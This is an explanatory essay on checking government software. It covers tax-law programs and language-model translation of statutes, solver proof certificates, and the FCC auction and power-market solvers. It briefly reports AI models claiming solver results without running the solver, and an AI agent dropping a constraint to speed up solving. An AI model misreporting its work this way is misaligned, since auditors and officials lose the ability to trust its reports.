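*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) avoids the need to know the correct result for each case by comparing similar cases, a method known as metamorphic testing. Suppose that under the law, more income can never increase a benefit. The tester runs the program on a household with £1,400 a month and on an otherwise identical household with £1,401. If the second household gets a larger benefit, the program is wrong. A computer can repeat the comparison on millions of invented households.

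The researchers drew up their comparisons with tax experts and tried them on OpenTaxSolver, a popular open-source tax program, for the tax years 2018 to 2021. According to *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025), the tests showed that OpenTaxSolver's developers had failed to update the code correctly for new legislation. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses language models to generate the tests and extends the method to comparisons across several similar people. If tax rates rise with income, for example, a second extra £1,000 of income should add at least as much tax as the first.

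The expected relation has to come from the statute and be one that the error would break. Robodebt's formula passes the extra-dollar test, since a higher annual income gives a higher average and a lower benefit. In the simplified example above, a better test would use the principle that earnings in one fortnight do not affect the benefit in another. If the woman earns an extra $1,300 in one of her working fortnights, her average rises by $50, and the program cuts her benefit by another $25 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. A tester who knew the law could have found the flaw by comparing two invented people, without using any tax data.

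Invented cases can still miss the rare household for which a program fails. A solver can sometimes determine whether a property holds in every possible case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives the example of a rule that tax owed is never negative. The tester uses the solver to search for an input that makes the program compute a negative amount. If the solver finds one, the tester can give that case to the programmers. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input the program accepts. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing a million tests, but it covers only that one property.

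*CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generates tests for Catala programs. It runs the program on one case, records which conditions applied, and looks for inputs that would change them. On programs for real French and American laws, it produced hundreds of thousands of distinct cases in less than seven hours of computing time. A crash or a conflict between exceptions is an error even if no one knows the right answer for that case. For the other cases, someone still has to specify relations the results should satisfy or check a sample by hand.

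### Using language models to translate the law

Translating law into code by hand is slow. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger note in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (2025) that each section of tax law takes hours to convert. Han, Takashima and colleagues report in *Law And Order* (2026) that Direct File, the US government's tax-filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build.

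Language models might turn a statute into a program faster, and an auditor could check the program. Once the model has written it, the agency can test it, freeze it and use it for every case without running the model again. If the model decided each case itself, an auditor would have to check a new and possibly unrepeatable output every time.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that the best models of the time calculated fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns correctly. Han and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare newer models' own calculations with those of programs the models had written. The models translated official tax forms and their instructions into code, with one small function for each calculated box on the form. The researchers ran the code on sample returns, found which boxes came out wrong, and had the model rewrite only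 the functions for those boxes. They then tested the finished program on returns the model had never seen, prepared by professional accountants. The table gives the percentage of returns for 2025 with every box correct.

| Model | Calculates the return itself, with web search | Writes a program in one attempt | Writes a program and repairs faulty boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
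| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models did better, at 95% and 92.5%, when they revised the program without the faulty boxes singled out. One mistake can also make a large share of the results wrong. On 2024 returns, the repaired GPT-5.5 program got only 35% right, mainly because it got the refund line wrong and so failed for everyone due a refund.

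A program can pass every test even though some of its code was never tested. The 51 test returns for 2024 reached 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches, the alternative paths the code takes under different conditions. Han and colleagues therefore also picked 50 boxes at random from Claude Opus 5.5's program and tried to prove that each always gave the same result as the reference code. They succeeded for 43. Six of the seven failures were due to the model's errors, and the seventh was due to an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions gave $200,000. An agency could use the same method to compare a new program with the one it has run for years, and might find mistakes in both.

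These models translated forms, which tax officials had already derived from the statute. If the officials had misread the law, even a perfect translation would reproduce their mistake. For example, a model that faithfully translated the Robodebt specification would have produced a program that averaged income.

Working from the law itself is harder. Lorenzo and colleagues had models write Catala from individual provisions of French law. The best model produced valid syntax for 93.3% of the provisions, but valid code can still misstate the law. In samples the researchers examined, models invented dates that were not in the provision, and one left out an exception. Current models are stronger than those in this experiment, but a lawyer should still check for the same errors.

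Another approach is to have people encode the statute and use the model only to turn each person's circumstances into facts for a reasoning program. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this on American tax problems with hand-written rules in Prolog, a language for logical deduction. GPT-4o calculated only 10% of the tax amounts correctly by itself, but 82% when Prolog did the reasoning. GPT-5.1 improved only from 82% to 83%. When the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5.1 fell to 66% by itself and 77% with Prolog. They found signs that models had seen the original problems in training, which may have inflated the first scores. On yes-or-no questions that needed no arithmetic, the models generally did better without Prolog.

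This approach uses the model on every case, so the model keeps making mistakes after launch. A partial remedy is to let the system decline to answer. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, gave GPT-5 a hundred tax cases under statutes that editors had made unambiguous. Answering directly, it got 76 right and 24 wrong. When the researchers accepted an answer only if a direct calculation and a generated Prolog program agreed, the system got 46 right and 6 wrong, and left 48 unanswered. An agency with enough staff to handle the unanswered cases might well prefer the second system, because waiting for an official usually does less harm than a wrong bill.

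An auditor should also confirm that the reasoning program ran. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, running a solver and reporting whether a conclusion followed. All five sometimes reported results that contradicted the solver, because they had not run it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% when it reported the result itself and 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver on its translations. The paper attributes the higher score to plausible assumptions that the model made but didn't write down. The higher score wouldn't justify such assumptions in a government decision, because a claimant can't dispute an assumption that isn't in the record.

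In most such experiments, the answer key comes from people who read the same law as the model. Bae instead used 10,901 yearly declarations in which South Korean listed companies state whether they are small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement advantages. Given exactly the relevant provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote rules that agreed with Bae's own reading of the law 98.9% of the time but with the declarations only 89.0% of the time. Some of that gap comes from missing ownership data and from companies' own errors. A programmer could easily miss a transitional provision at the end of a 2014 decree, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, because the main text of the statute does not mention it. Bae's rule matched 83–86% of the declarations for 2015 to 2017 without that provision and 89–90% with it.

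Outside records help catch a programmer's own misreading of the statute, but they show what people did, which may itself be unlawful. For example, the Australian department's averaging formula would have scored perfectly if tested against the debts the department raised from averages.

### Words that a program cannot settle

Suppose the heating allowance also covers "reasonable" repair costs. Lawyers call words like "reasonable" open-textured, because the statute leaves their application to judgement in each case. A better translator can't solve this problem, because the text contains no definite rule to turn into code.

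Bae found this problem in German hospital law, which requires hospitals to perform a minimum number of certain operations. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% during the period Bae studied. A program that only compares a hospital's count with the minimum cannot reproduce those decisions.

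Defenders of encoded law reply that such words should be left to an official. Lorenzo and colleagues point out that formal logic can represent legal reasoning if people supply the values of the vague terms, as they did for a well-known 1986 program for the British Nationality Act. The heating program would prompt an official to decide whether a £180 boiler repair was reasonable, record the answer and the reasons, and calculate everything else. An auditor could then run the case with the opposite answer to see whether that judgement affected the result, and would know to examine it if it did.

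This is a good answer when the vague word is one input among many. It helps much less when nearly the whole decision depends on that word, as with the modified van in the Australian disability scheme, where the program would do little more than record the official's opinion.

An agency under pressure may also replace the word "reasonable" with a number, such as "no more than £200". That makes the decision reproducible, but the program then rejects a £210 repair on a remote island where nobody charges less. The £200 limit is a new rule, and the agency needs legal authority for it. An auditor can look for such rules by listing every number in the code and checking which provision each one came from.

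## Checking a solver's answer without trusting the solver

An auditor who doubts a rule program's answer can trace it back to a condition in the code. A solver's answer is much harder to trace, because the solver may have rejected millions of combinations before reaching it. Governments still need solvers where one person's result depends on everyone else's. In *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, Gocht and Nordström (2022) list kidney transplants, government auctions and the matching of children with adoptive families among the uses of solvers. They also warn that even the best solvers sometimes return "solutions" that break the constraints, or wrongly report that a solution is optimal.

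In the dormitory example, anyone can check a list of 100 students, but the housing office needs a certificate to prove that no acceptable list exists, or that 97 is the most students it can house. Pandey (2026) points out in *The Refutation Gap* that people often accept such claims with no evidence beyond the solver's output.

### A certificate small enough to check by hand

Suppose a health department has 24 nurses and 6 vans. A town clinic needs six nurses and one van, and treats 500 patients a week. A village clinic needs four nurses and two vans, and treats 400. With x town clinics and y village clinics, and patients counted in hundreds, the problem is:

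```
maximise    5x + 4y
nurses      6x + 4y ≤ 24
vans         x + 2y ≤ 6
            x ≥ 0,  y ≥ 0
```

A solver proposes four town clinics and no village clinics. This plan uses all 24 nurses and four of the vans, so it is allowed, and it treats 2,000 patients. To find out how much better another plan could be, take three quarters of the nurse constraint and half of the van constraint, and add them:

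```
¾ of nurses    4.5x + 3y ≤ 18
½ of vans      0.5x +  y ≤  3
sum              5x + 4y ≤ 21
```

The left side of the sum is the number of patients, so no plan, including those nobody thought of, can treat more than 2,100. Checking this argument takes a minute.

The certificate consists of the two multipliers, ¾ and ½, which amount to valuing each nurse at 75 patients and each van at 50. At those values, the nurses and vans for a town clinic are worth 500 patients and those for a village clinic 400, which is exactly how many each clinic treats. The department's whole stock is worth 2,100, so it can't treat more than 2,100 patients. An auditor can check this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers, and badly chosen ones wouldn't lead the auditor to a false conclusion. Adding the two constraints unchanged, for example, gives 7x + 6y ≤ 30, which proves only that the department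 can't treat more than 3,000 patients.

The optimality gap is the difference between the score of the best plan found and the best proven limit on any plan's score. Here the plan scores 20 and the limit is 21, so the gap is 1, or 5% of 20. If the solver ran out of time at this point, the department could still say that no plan would treat over 5% more patients than this one.

Three town clinics and one and a half village clinics would reach the limit of 21, using all the nurses and vans to treat 2,100 patients, but the department can't open half a clinic. Whole clinics give whole-number scores, so only a score of 21 could beat 20. Each town clinic adds 5 to the score, so opening zero to four of them would leave 21, 16, 11, 6 or 1 for the village clinics to supply. Each village clinic adds 4, and only 16 is a multiple of four. A score of 21 would therefore need one town clinic and four village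 clinics, which would take nine vans. The department has six, so 20 is the best possible score and the gap is closed.

Larger problems have far too many combinations to list like this, so solvers split them into cases and prove a limit for each. In this example, any plan has either at most one village clinic or at least two:

- **At most one (y ≤ 1).** Five sixths of the nurse constraint plus two thirds of y ≤ 1 gives 5x + 4y ≤ 20⅔. The score is a whole number, so it is at most 20.
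- **At least two (y ≥ 2).** Five times the van constraint gives 5x + 10y ≤ 30. Since 6y is at least 12, subtracting it leaves 5x + 4y ≤ 18.

This method is called branch and bound. A real solver may split a problem many thousands of times, and the certificate must contain the argument for every case.

A small gap in the total can still make a big difference to particular people. Three town clinics and one village clinic would treat 1,900 patients. The best plan would treat 100 more but leave the village without a clinic. If the department had accepted any plan within 15% of the proven limit, both plans would have qualified, and the certificate would have given no reason to prefer either. An agency should decide in advance how small the gap must be before the solver stops, and how it will choose between equally good plans.

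### What the solver writes and what the checker tests

In proof logging, a solver records its reasoning as it searches, and a much simpler program called a proof checker tests each step. The checker will catch a wrong answer, even one caused by faulty hardware, although Gocht and Nordström note that proof logging doesn't show the solver is free of bugs. A third party can also store the proof and audit it later with independently written software.

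SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once, have the most established proof logs. They express each condition as a clause, a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, explains that in the standard format, DRAT, the solver essentially just prints each new clause it derives. The main track of the SAT competitions has required proofs for about a decade.

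Suppose the dormitory rules require that Ann or Ben gets a place, and that Ben gets one only if Ann does. The solver writes the line "Ann gets a place". To test it, the checker assumes that Ann gets no place. Then Ben must get one, but he can't have one without Ann, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore accepts the line and can use it in later steps. If the solver reaches a contradiction without assuming anything, no allocation can satisfy all the rules.

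Clauses are poorly suited to counting. With resolution, the basic method of combining clauses, a proof that 101 students can't each have one of 100 single rooms would be astronomically long. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) cites the classical result that such proofs grow exponentially, whereas proofs that add and divide inequalities stay manageable.

VeriPB, a newer format with a checker of the same name, uses inequalities. Suppose the dean has listed Ann, Ben and Cem as incompatible with one another. Let a, b and c each be 1 if that student gets a place and 0 otherwise:

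```
1.             a + b ≤ 1
2.             b + c ≤ 1
3.             a + c ≤ 1
add all three  2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3
divide by 2    a + b + c ≤ 1.5
round down     a + b + c ≤ 1
```

Rounding down is valid because the number of students is whole. The solver can record this derivation in one line, `pol 1 2 + 3 + 2 d ;`, and the checker then adds constraints 1, 2 and 3 and divides the result by 2 itself. VeriPB stores constraints in an equivalent "at least" form, so it rounds up instead.

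The same reasoning works for larger groups. If the housing office could sort all 400 students into 99 groups whose members are incompatible with one another, that would prove it can't fill 100 places, because each group can supply at most one student. Most real lists can't be sorted this neatly, so their proofs need many more steps.

To prove that a solution is optimal, a solver logs the solution, adds a constraint requiring a better one, and derives a contradiction. For the clinics, it would log the plan that scores 20, add 5x + 4y ≥ 21, and show that no plan satisfies all the constraints.

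The checker may have bugs too, so Koops and colleagues check each proof in two stages. VeriPB rewrites the proof to spell out every step, then a program called CakePB checks the rewritten proof against the original problem. A bug in VeriPB therefore can't make CakePB accept a false result.

CakePB's developers have formally verified it, meaning they wrote a mathematical proof that the program is correct and had a computer check the proof. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) sets out the guarantee for the version that reads clauses. If CakePB reports that it has verified a problem as unsatisfiable, the clauses in the input file have no solution. The guarantee extends to the machine code that the processor runs, but it assumes that the developers modelled the processor and file system correctly. If CakePB runs out of memory, it reports an error rather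 than a false result.

### How often solvers are wrong, and what proofs cost

Agencies would probably use integer programming solvers for problems like the clinic plan, and most of these solvers can't produce such proofs. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, explain that virtually all of them tolerate small errors and calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Version 10.0 of SCIP, an open-source solver, added a mode that calculates exactly and can write a certificate in the VIPR format.

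Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, measured both the errors and the overhead of catching them. They studied a method that divides an optimisation problem between two programs. One finds conditions that every solution must meet, such as "choose at least one of these three options". The other, the optimiser, looks for the best hitting set, meaning the best choice that meets all the conditions found so far. If this choice also solves the full problem, no solution can be better. But if the optimiser wrongly reports that its choice is the best, the final answer may be wrong.

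The researchers ran this method on 1,786 benchmark problems, allowing an hour for each. It solved 951 with the commercial solver Gurobi as the optimiser, and 762 with an exact version of SCIP that predates version 10.0. The best version that could produce proofs used Gurobi for much of the searching, then used RoundingSat, a proof-logging solver, to re-establish the final optimum. It solved 746 problems, or 741 with logging switched on.

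The proofs showed that Gurobi had wrongly reported optimality nine times across four problems. Exact SCIP also gave four wrong results, even though its exact arithmetic is meant to prevent rounding errors. Logging the proofs slowed solving by a median of 10.7%, but it at least doubled the solving time for a tenth of the problems. Checking a proof took a median of 5.88 times as long as solving the problem. VeriPB finished checking 712 of the 741 proofs within its ten-hour limit.

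Errors were rare, occurring on four of more than 900 problems, though an agency's own problems may be easier or harder. But without a proof, an agency that relied on one of the false claims would have had no warning. An extra hour of checking could be a serious problem for a power market that has to set prices every day, but would hardly matter to a university that allocates rooms once a year. A greater obstacle may be that the version with proofs solved about a fifth fewer problems than Gurobi did.

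Checking can be much faster than this. Koops and colleagues tested RoundingSat on problems from a 2024 solver competition and found a median logging overhead of 2.7%. Checking, including the formally verified stage, took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving, and less than about nine times as long for 95% of the proofs. Checking ran out of memory or disk space on ten of the 555 problems RoundingSat solved. These were different problems, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 588%.

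Performance also depends on the solver. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes proof logging for a solver that satisfies as many weighted preferences as it can. The median logging overhead was 19%, but the paper calls the overhead of checking the proofs too high for practical use.

Proofs can also become too large to check. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports on a mathematical problem whose certificate from a single run would have exceeded a terabyte. The researchers split the problem into 38 parts, whose certificates came to 14 gigabytes, and the checker confirmed them all in about 33 minutes of processor time. But no certificate shows that the 38 parts together cover the whole problem. In the clinic example, the split is obviously complete, because every plan has either at most one village clinic or at least two.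 When the split is more complicated, an auditor should ask for a proof that no case is missing.

A checker's rejection doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong. Pandey had relied on a solver alone for 121 results, each stating that a circuit for a small test problem was the smallest possible. When Pandey's usual solver, run through a standard interface, wrote proofs that a checker rejected, Pandey had to switch to another solver. The checker accepted DRAT proofs for 111 of the results, and a simple counting argument settled the other ten, so none of the original claims turned out to be false. An agency whose proof is rejected should treat its result as unproven and shouldn't announce that it was false.

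### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to one input file, so an auditor has to confirm that the agency used that file. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) describes how to recheck a claimed optimum without running an optimiser. The check first compared the input file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with the recorded one. It then compared two versions of the problem number by number and tested the proposed solution against every constraint. Finally, it proved the limit on how good any solution could be by testing 14,981 inequalities involving prices similar to the nurse and van prices above.

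Even with the right file, exact and approximate arithmetic can give different answers. Suppose a law divides a fund equally among three regions, and a programmer enters each share as 0.33333333 and requires the shares to total 1. They total 0.99999999. A solver that tolerates errors of up to one in a million accepts this, while an exact checker correctly reports that no solution exists. The programmer should have entered each share as the fraction 1/3.

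Tolerances can also change decisions. Suppose an agency may spend money in a district only if it opens an office there. Programmers often express this as "spending ≤ £1 billion × open", where "open" must be 0 or 1. If the solver treats 0.000001 as close enough to 0, the agency can spend £1,000 in a district where it has officially opened no office. An auditor can catch this by rounding every yes-or-no value to exactly 0 or 1 and checking all the constraints again.

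A more serious risk is that the constraints don't describe the real problem. Szeider points out that a mistake in writing them can make a problem look impossible when it has solutions, and the certificate will still be valid. *PBLEAN* addresses this with the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The user defines the original problem in Lean and proves once that the translation into constraints is correct. Combining that proof with a solver's certificate gives a theorem about the original problem.

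Szeider's main example has the same structure as the dormitory problem, because it asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. The largest network had 101 points and 2,526 links. RoundingSat solved it in 29 seconds, and Lean took about three and a half minutes to check a proof of about 63,000 lines. The housing office has 400 students, so its proof might be much longer.

Many modelling languages let people write a general rule, such as "no two incompatible students may both get a place". A program called a grounder then expands the rule into a separate condition for each listed pair. If a bug drops one pair, the solver can produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) presents a grounder that logs each step of the expansion and a checker that replays those steps. Checking usually added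 no more than two to three times the original running time, but the checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 problems the grounder had completed. The system handles only a limited form of logic, and nobody has formally verified the checker yet.

None of these methods can show that the dean's list includes every feuding pair, or that the department should maximise the number of patients when villagers have to travel further for treatment. Comparing the model with outside information can reveal some of these errors. For example, Pandey also designed circuits for real encryption methods, and the program built the wrong mathematical description of one method. Pandey discovered the error by comparing the size of the resulting circuit with a published figure. The circuit would have passed a check against the wrong description.

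### Models and proofs written by AI

People often rewrite a model to make it easier to solve, and AI agents can now do this too, but an agent may speed up the solver by dropping a constraint. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, present a checker that accepts the rewritten model only if a certificate proves that any allowed solution of either model can be converted into an allowed solution of the other that is at least as good. The two models then have the same best score.

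In one example, goods must pass through two links in a row. Opening one link costs 1 and opening the other costs 2. The agent replaces these two decisions with a single decision to open both for 3. This rules out the wasteful plan of opening one link and sending nothing, which the original model allowed. The checker accepts the change because that plan could never be the best.

Bai and colleagues certified an AI-written version of each of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection. The median check took 0.312 seconds, not counting the time needed to import the models or produce the certificates. In one case, the AI agent cut a model from 27.3 million numerical entries to 138,331, and checking the change took about ten seconds. The checker rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates in the researchers' tests, although nobody has formally verified the checker itself.

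For a government, it may not be enough that the original and rewritten models have the same best score. If two allocations tie for that score, a solver might return one with the original model and the other with the rewritten model, and different people would get places. The agency could avoid this by writing its tie-breaking rule into the original model, so that the checker has to account for it.

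In Bai and colleagues' design, nobody has to trust the agent that rewrote the model or whoever wrote the certificate, so either a solver or a language model can supply the proof. Such a proof establishes a mathematical statement. A later section covers the separate problem of proving that a particular AI model produced a particular output.

People still have to read the statement that the AI proved. Suppose the health department asks a language model to write the constraints as well as the proof, and the model leaves out the limit on vans. The best plan under the remaining constraints is six village clinics, which would treat 2,400 patients. The proof is short and correct, since the nurse constraint alone rules out anything better, but the plan needs twelve vans and the department has six.

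## Where regulators have accepted solver results

Regulators relied on solvers for important decisions before most solvers could log their proofs. They had to decide which answers to check and what to do when a solver ran out of time.

### Buying back television channels

Wireless companies wanted frequencies that US television stations were using. In 2012 Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to buy stations' rights and sell the freed frequencies to wireless companies. The remaining stations would have to fit into fewer channels. The auction ran from March 2016 to April 2017 and raised $19.8 billion, according to *Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking*. The FCC paid $10.05 billion of this to 175 broadcasters, and more than $7 billion was left after costs to pay down the national debt.

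The FCC bought the rights in a reverse auction, in which the price falls. Its opening offer to WCBS in New York was $900 million, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC releases incentive auction opening bid prices*. In each round, a station could accept a lower price or drop out and stay on air. It could drop out only if a channel was available for it alongside all the other stations staying on air, so the software checked this before lowering the station's price. If no channel was available, the price froze, and the station would sell at that price if the auction succeeded at that stage.

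The FCC published the data for this check in two files, and *Role of Feasibility Checking in the Reverse Auction* (Tarnutzer, 2014) shows sample rows. The domain file lists the channels each station may use. Station 10001, for example, may use channels 2 to 6, 19 to 21 and 48 to 51. The interference file lists pairs of stations that would interfere with each other. One row prevents station 10036 from sharing any channel from 2 to 4 with station 10057 or any of five others. Other rows cover neighbouring channels. FCC engineers derived these pairs from a simulation of how far each signal reaches. The 2015 files covered 2,990 American and Canadian stations and contained 2,575,466 forbidden combinations.

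The FCC's *Broadcast Incentive Auction Scheduled To Begin on March 29, 2016* (2015) uses these files to define an acceptable channel plan. Each station must either go off the air or get a channel in its domain that avoids every forbidden combination. Stations that do not sell must stay in their original band, and stations that sell must get an option they agreed to. A programmer could turn this definition into a short test. Outsiders were using the FCC's interference data well before the auction. In *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions*, Kearns and Dworkin (2014) ran their own solver checks to study how many channels the FCC could clear nationwide.

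The FCC's solver, SATFC, turned each question into true-or-false statements such as "station 10001 uses channel 20" and ran eight search methods on them in parallel. It could return "yes" with a list of channels, "no", or "unknown" if time ran out. The auction treated "unknown" as "no". *Solving the Station Repacking Problem* (Fréchette, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why this was safe. After a wrong "yes", a station might drop out and have no channel to use, which could wreck the auction. A wrong "no" only cost the government money, though a single unsolved problem could cost millions.

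Suppose the price for a station has fallen to $40 million, and its owner would sell for $25 million. The station could stay on air if two of its neighbours swapped channels, but the solver times out before finding the swap. The timeout is not evidence that the station has to go off air, but the price still freezes at $40 million. As *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains, the government then either pays more than it had to or buys a station it did not want.

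*Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking* tested SATFC on 10,000 of the harder problems from simulated auctions, with a limit of one minute each. SATFC returned "yes" for 9,482 and "no" for 121, and timed out on 397. Fewer than 3% of problems in the main television band were this hard, and SATFC solved 99.9% of all problems in the national simulations. Replacing SATFC with the commercial solver Gurobi raised the average cost of a simulated auction by $2.39 billion. The researchers had built SATFC themselves and had to model what each station was worth to its owner, so the real savings may have been quite different. But the simulations show that a few extra timeouts can be very expensive.

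### What outsiders can recheck in the auction

The FCC's *Incentive Auction Closing and Channel Reassignment Public Notice* (2017) announced the final channel assignments, which anyone can test against the two files. That test also confirms many of the solver's earlier answers, because a channel plan that works still works after some stations are removed. The final plan therefore shows that, in the last stage of the auction, there was room for each station that ended up staying in its band.

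Confirming a "yes" about a station that later sold takes more work, because the station is missing from the final plan. An outsider has to reconstruct which other stations were staying when its price last fell, then find channels for those stations and this one. The FCC made this possible in April 2019, when it released the bids and status of every station in every round. TV Technology's *FCC Reveals Losing Bids, Bidders in TV Incentive Auction* reports that 858 stations had been willing to give up spectrum, far more than the FCC bought. The solver's code was already public, with a first official release in October 2014, according to *SATFC* by Fréchette, Newman and colleagues. Outsiders can also use a different solver, because any valid list of channels confirms the "yes".

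Frozen prices are harder to review. According to the FCC's *Reverse Auction Bidding System User Guide* (2016), a station in the main band became "provisionally winning" whenever the system was "unable to find" a channel for it. The station therefore got the same status whether the solver proved that no channel was available or ran out of time. The bid and result files described in the FCC's *Broadcast Incentive Auction Public Reporting System Data Files* (2019) don't show which occurred, because they have no field for the solver's answer. Running SATFC again may not show it either, since a timeout depends partly on the speed of the computer.

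An outsider could give the same question to a solver that logs proofs. If the solver proved that the station could not fit, the freeze was necessary. If it found a channel plan, the government had probably stopped lowering the price too soon. This would be a useful audit of how much the timeouts cost, but the outsider could not do it until two years after the auction closed.

Some things still had to be taken on trust. Checking a channel plan against the interference file doesn't test whether the simulation behind the file predicted interference correctly. SATFC's developers also could not share the simulated auctions they used to tune it, though this matters less because poor tuning makes a solver slower but doesn't make an invalid channel plan valid.

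Besides avoiding interference, the FCC wanted the final plan to keep as many stations as possible on their old channels, limit new interference and avoid expensive moves. Anyone can count how many stations moved, but the FCC would need a proof of optimality to show that no other plan would have moved fewer.

### Choosing which power stations run

Solvers in the television auction mostly had to find channel plans that worked, while those in electricity markets have to find a cheap schedule. In a US day-ahead market, generating companies submit offers for the next day, and the market operator uses a solver to choose which plants run in each hour. The solver has to account for each plant's startup cost and the minimum output at which it can run. Operators have only a few hours, so they accept a schedule within a set optimality gap, or the best one found when time runs out.

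Suppose a region needs one more plant for one hour. Plant A would cost $5,000 and plant B $5,004, and whichever runs would be paid $6,000. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the operator can accept any cost up to $5,005, so the solver may stop with either plant selected. Choosing B instead of A adds $4 to the total cost, but it means B's owner makes $996 and A's owner makes nothing instead of $1,000.

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren found the same problem in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using offers from 276 generating units in New England. They produced eleven schedules with an older solution method, all within 1.82% of the lowest possible cost. Depending on the schedule, 109 to 141 units earned a different surplus than they would have under the cheapest schedule.

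The researchers then used branch and bound, the method most US operators were adopting, and examined the schedules it found before reaching the optimal one. The first cost only $398 more than the optimum of about $8.07 million, a gap of 0.005%. But it resulted in an electricity price of $114.95 per megawatt-hour in one hour, compared with $59.72 under the optimal schedule. Units 7 and 8 had submitted identical costs and operating limits, but only the optimal schedule gave them the same work.

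A smaller gap did not reliably bring payments closer to the optimal ones. In a fuller model of the same market, the solver found 38 schedules before the best one. Under the seventeenth, units' surpluses differed from the optimal ones by $0.04 per megawatt-hour on average. The next four schedules had lower total costs, but the average difference rose to at least $0.17. An operator that tightens its tolerance therefore saves money overall but can't promise any particular plant a fairer result.

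US operators reduce the problem with make-whole payments, which cover any part of a scheduled plant's offered costs that its market revenue does not. If the hour's revenue in the example were only $4,800, the operator would pay an extra $200 to A or $204 to B, depending on which ran. Either plant would break even, so neither owner would mind which one the solver chose. With revenue of $6,000, however, either plant would cover its costs without a make-whole payment, and the one left out would still miss about $1,000 in profit.

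The results from New England fit this reasoning. In the simple model, make-whole payments removed almost all the differences between the branch-and-bound schedules and the optimum. The differences of $0.04 and $0.17 in the fuller model remained after these payments. Make-whole payments can also tempt companies to distort their offers. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, cites JP Morgan's conduct in California, which led to a $410 million settlement.

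Eldridge and colleagues also show that solving the problem perfectly may not help. In their example, five identical plants can each supply 25 megawatts at $15 per megawatt-hour, and the market needs four of them. Five schedules are equally cheap, each leaving out a different plant. Under the usual pricing method the price is $25, so each of the four plants that run makes a $250 profit and the fifth makes nothing. A proof of optimality would be valid for all five schedules.

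Their remedy is to calculate prices as if plants could run partially, even though the real schedule can't include half a plant. In the example, this lowers the price to $15, at which the five plants make no profit whether they run or not, so none loses by being left out. Eldridge and colleagues tested the method on data from PJM, a large US market operator. Using a near-optimal schedule instead of the best one found shifted payments worth an average of 0.80% of total cost under the usual pricing method, and 0.01% under the best version of the new one. On a smaller test system, the figures were 10.1% and 0.12%.

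This is strong evidence that operators could make payments much less dependent on which near-optimal schedule the solver finds, but it does not settle which prices are best. In the five-plant example, profit for other plants that can produce at $10 would fall from $375 to $125. Eldridge and colleagues acknowledge that no pricing method is best on every measure, including efficiency, simplicity and fairness.

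European markets generally leave sellers to build start-up costs and similar constraints into their own offers. If a plant costs $2,000 to start and $3,000 an hour to run, its owner has to guess how long the plant will run and set a price that recovers both costs. The operator makes fewer of the choices that caused trouble in New England, but a seller who guesses badly bears the loss. Exceptions include a Spanish rule that lets a seller set a minimum income.

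An operator can check with little computation that a schedule meets demand and respects every plant's limits, but it usually has to trust the solver's calculation that the schedule is within 0.1% of the optimum. A plant's owner can't repeat that calculation from its own bill because it would need every competitor's offer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees most US wholesale markets, has released data for two days in 2009 from PJM's market, which Eldridge and colleagues used for their tests. The data let researchers examine the method but don't help an owner contest yesterday's schedule.

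### Approving railway signalling and aircraft software

An interlocking is a railway system that controls points and signals so that two trains never receive conflicting routes. Engineers can use a solver to search the possible states of the interlocking's software for one that gives green signals to two conflicting routes. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the manufacturer can submit the result as safety evidence.

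The dangerous mistake here is for the solver to report wrongly that no unsafe state exists, because the railway may then put faulty software into service. The FCC feared the opposite mistake. If the solver wrongly reports an unsafe state, engineers can replay it and discover that it can't occur. When the solver times out, engineers must treat the software as unproven.

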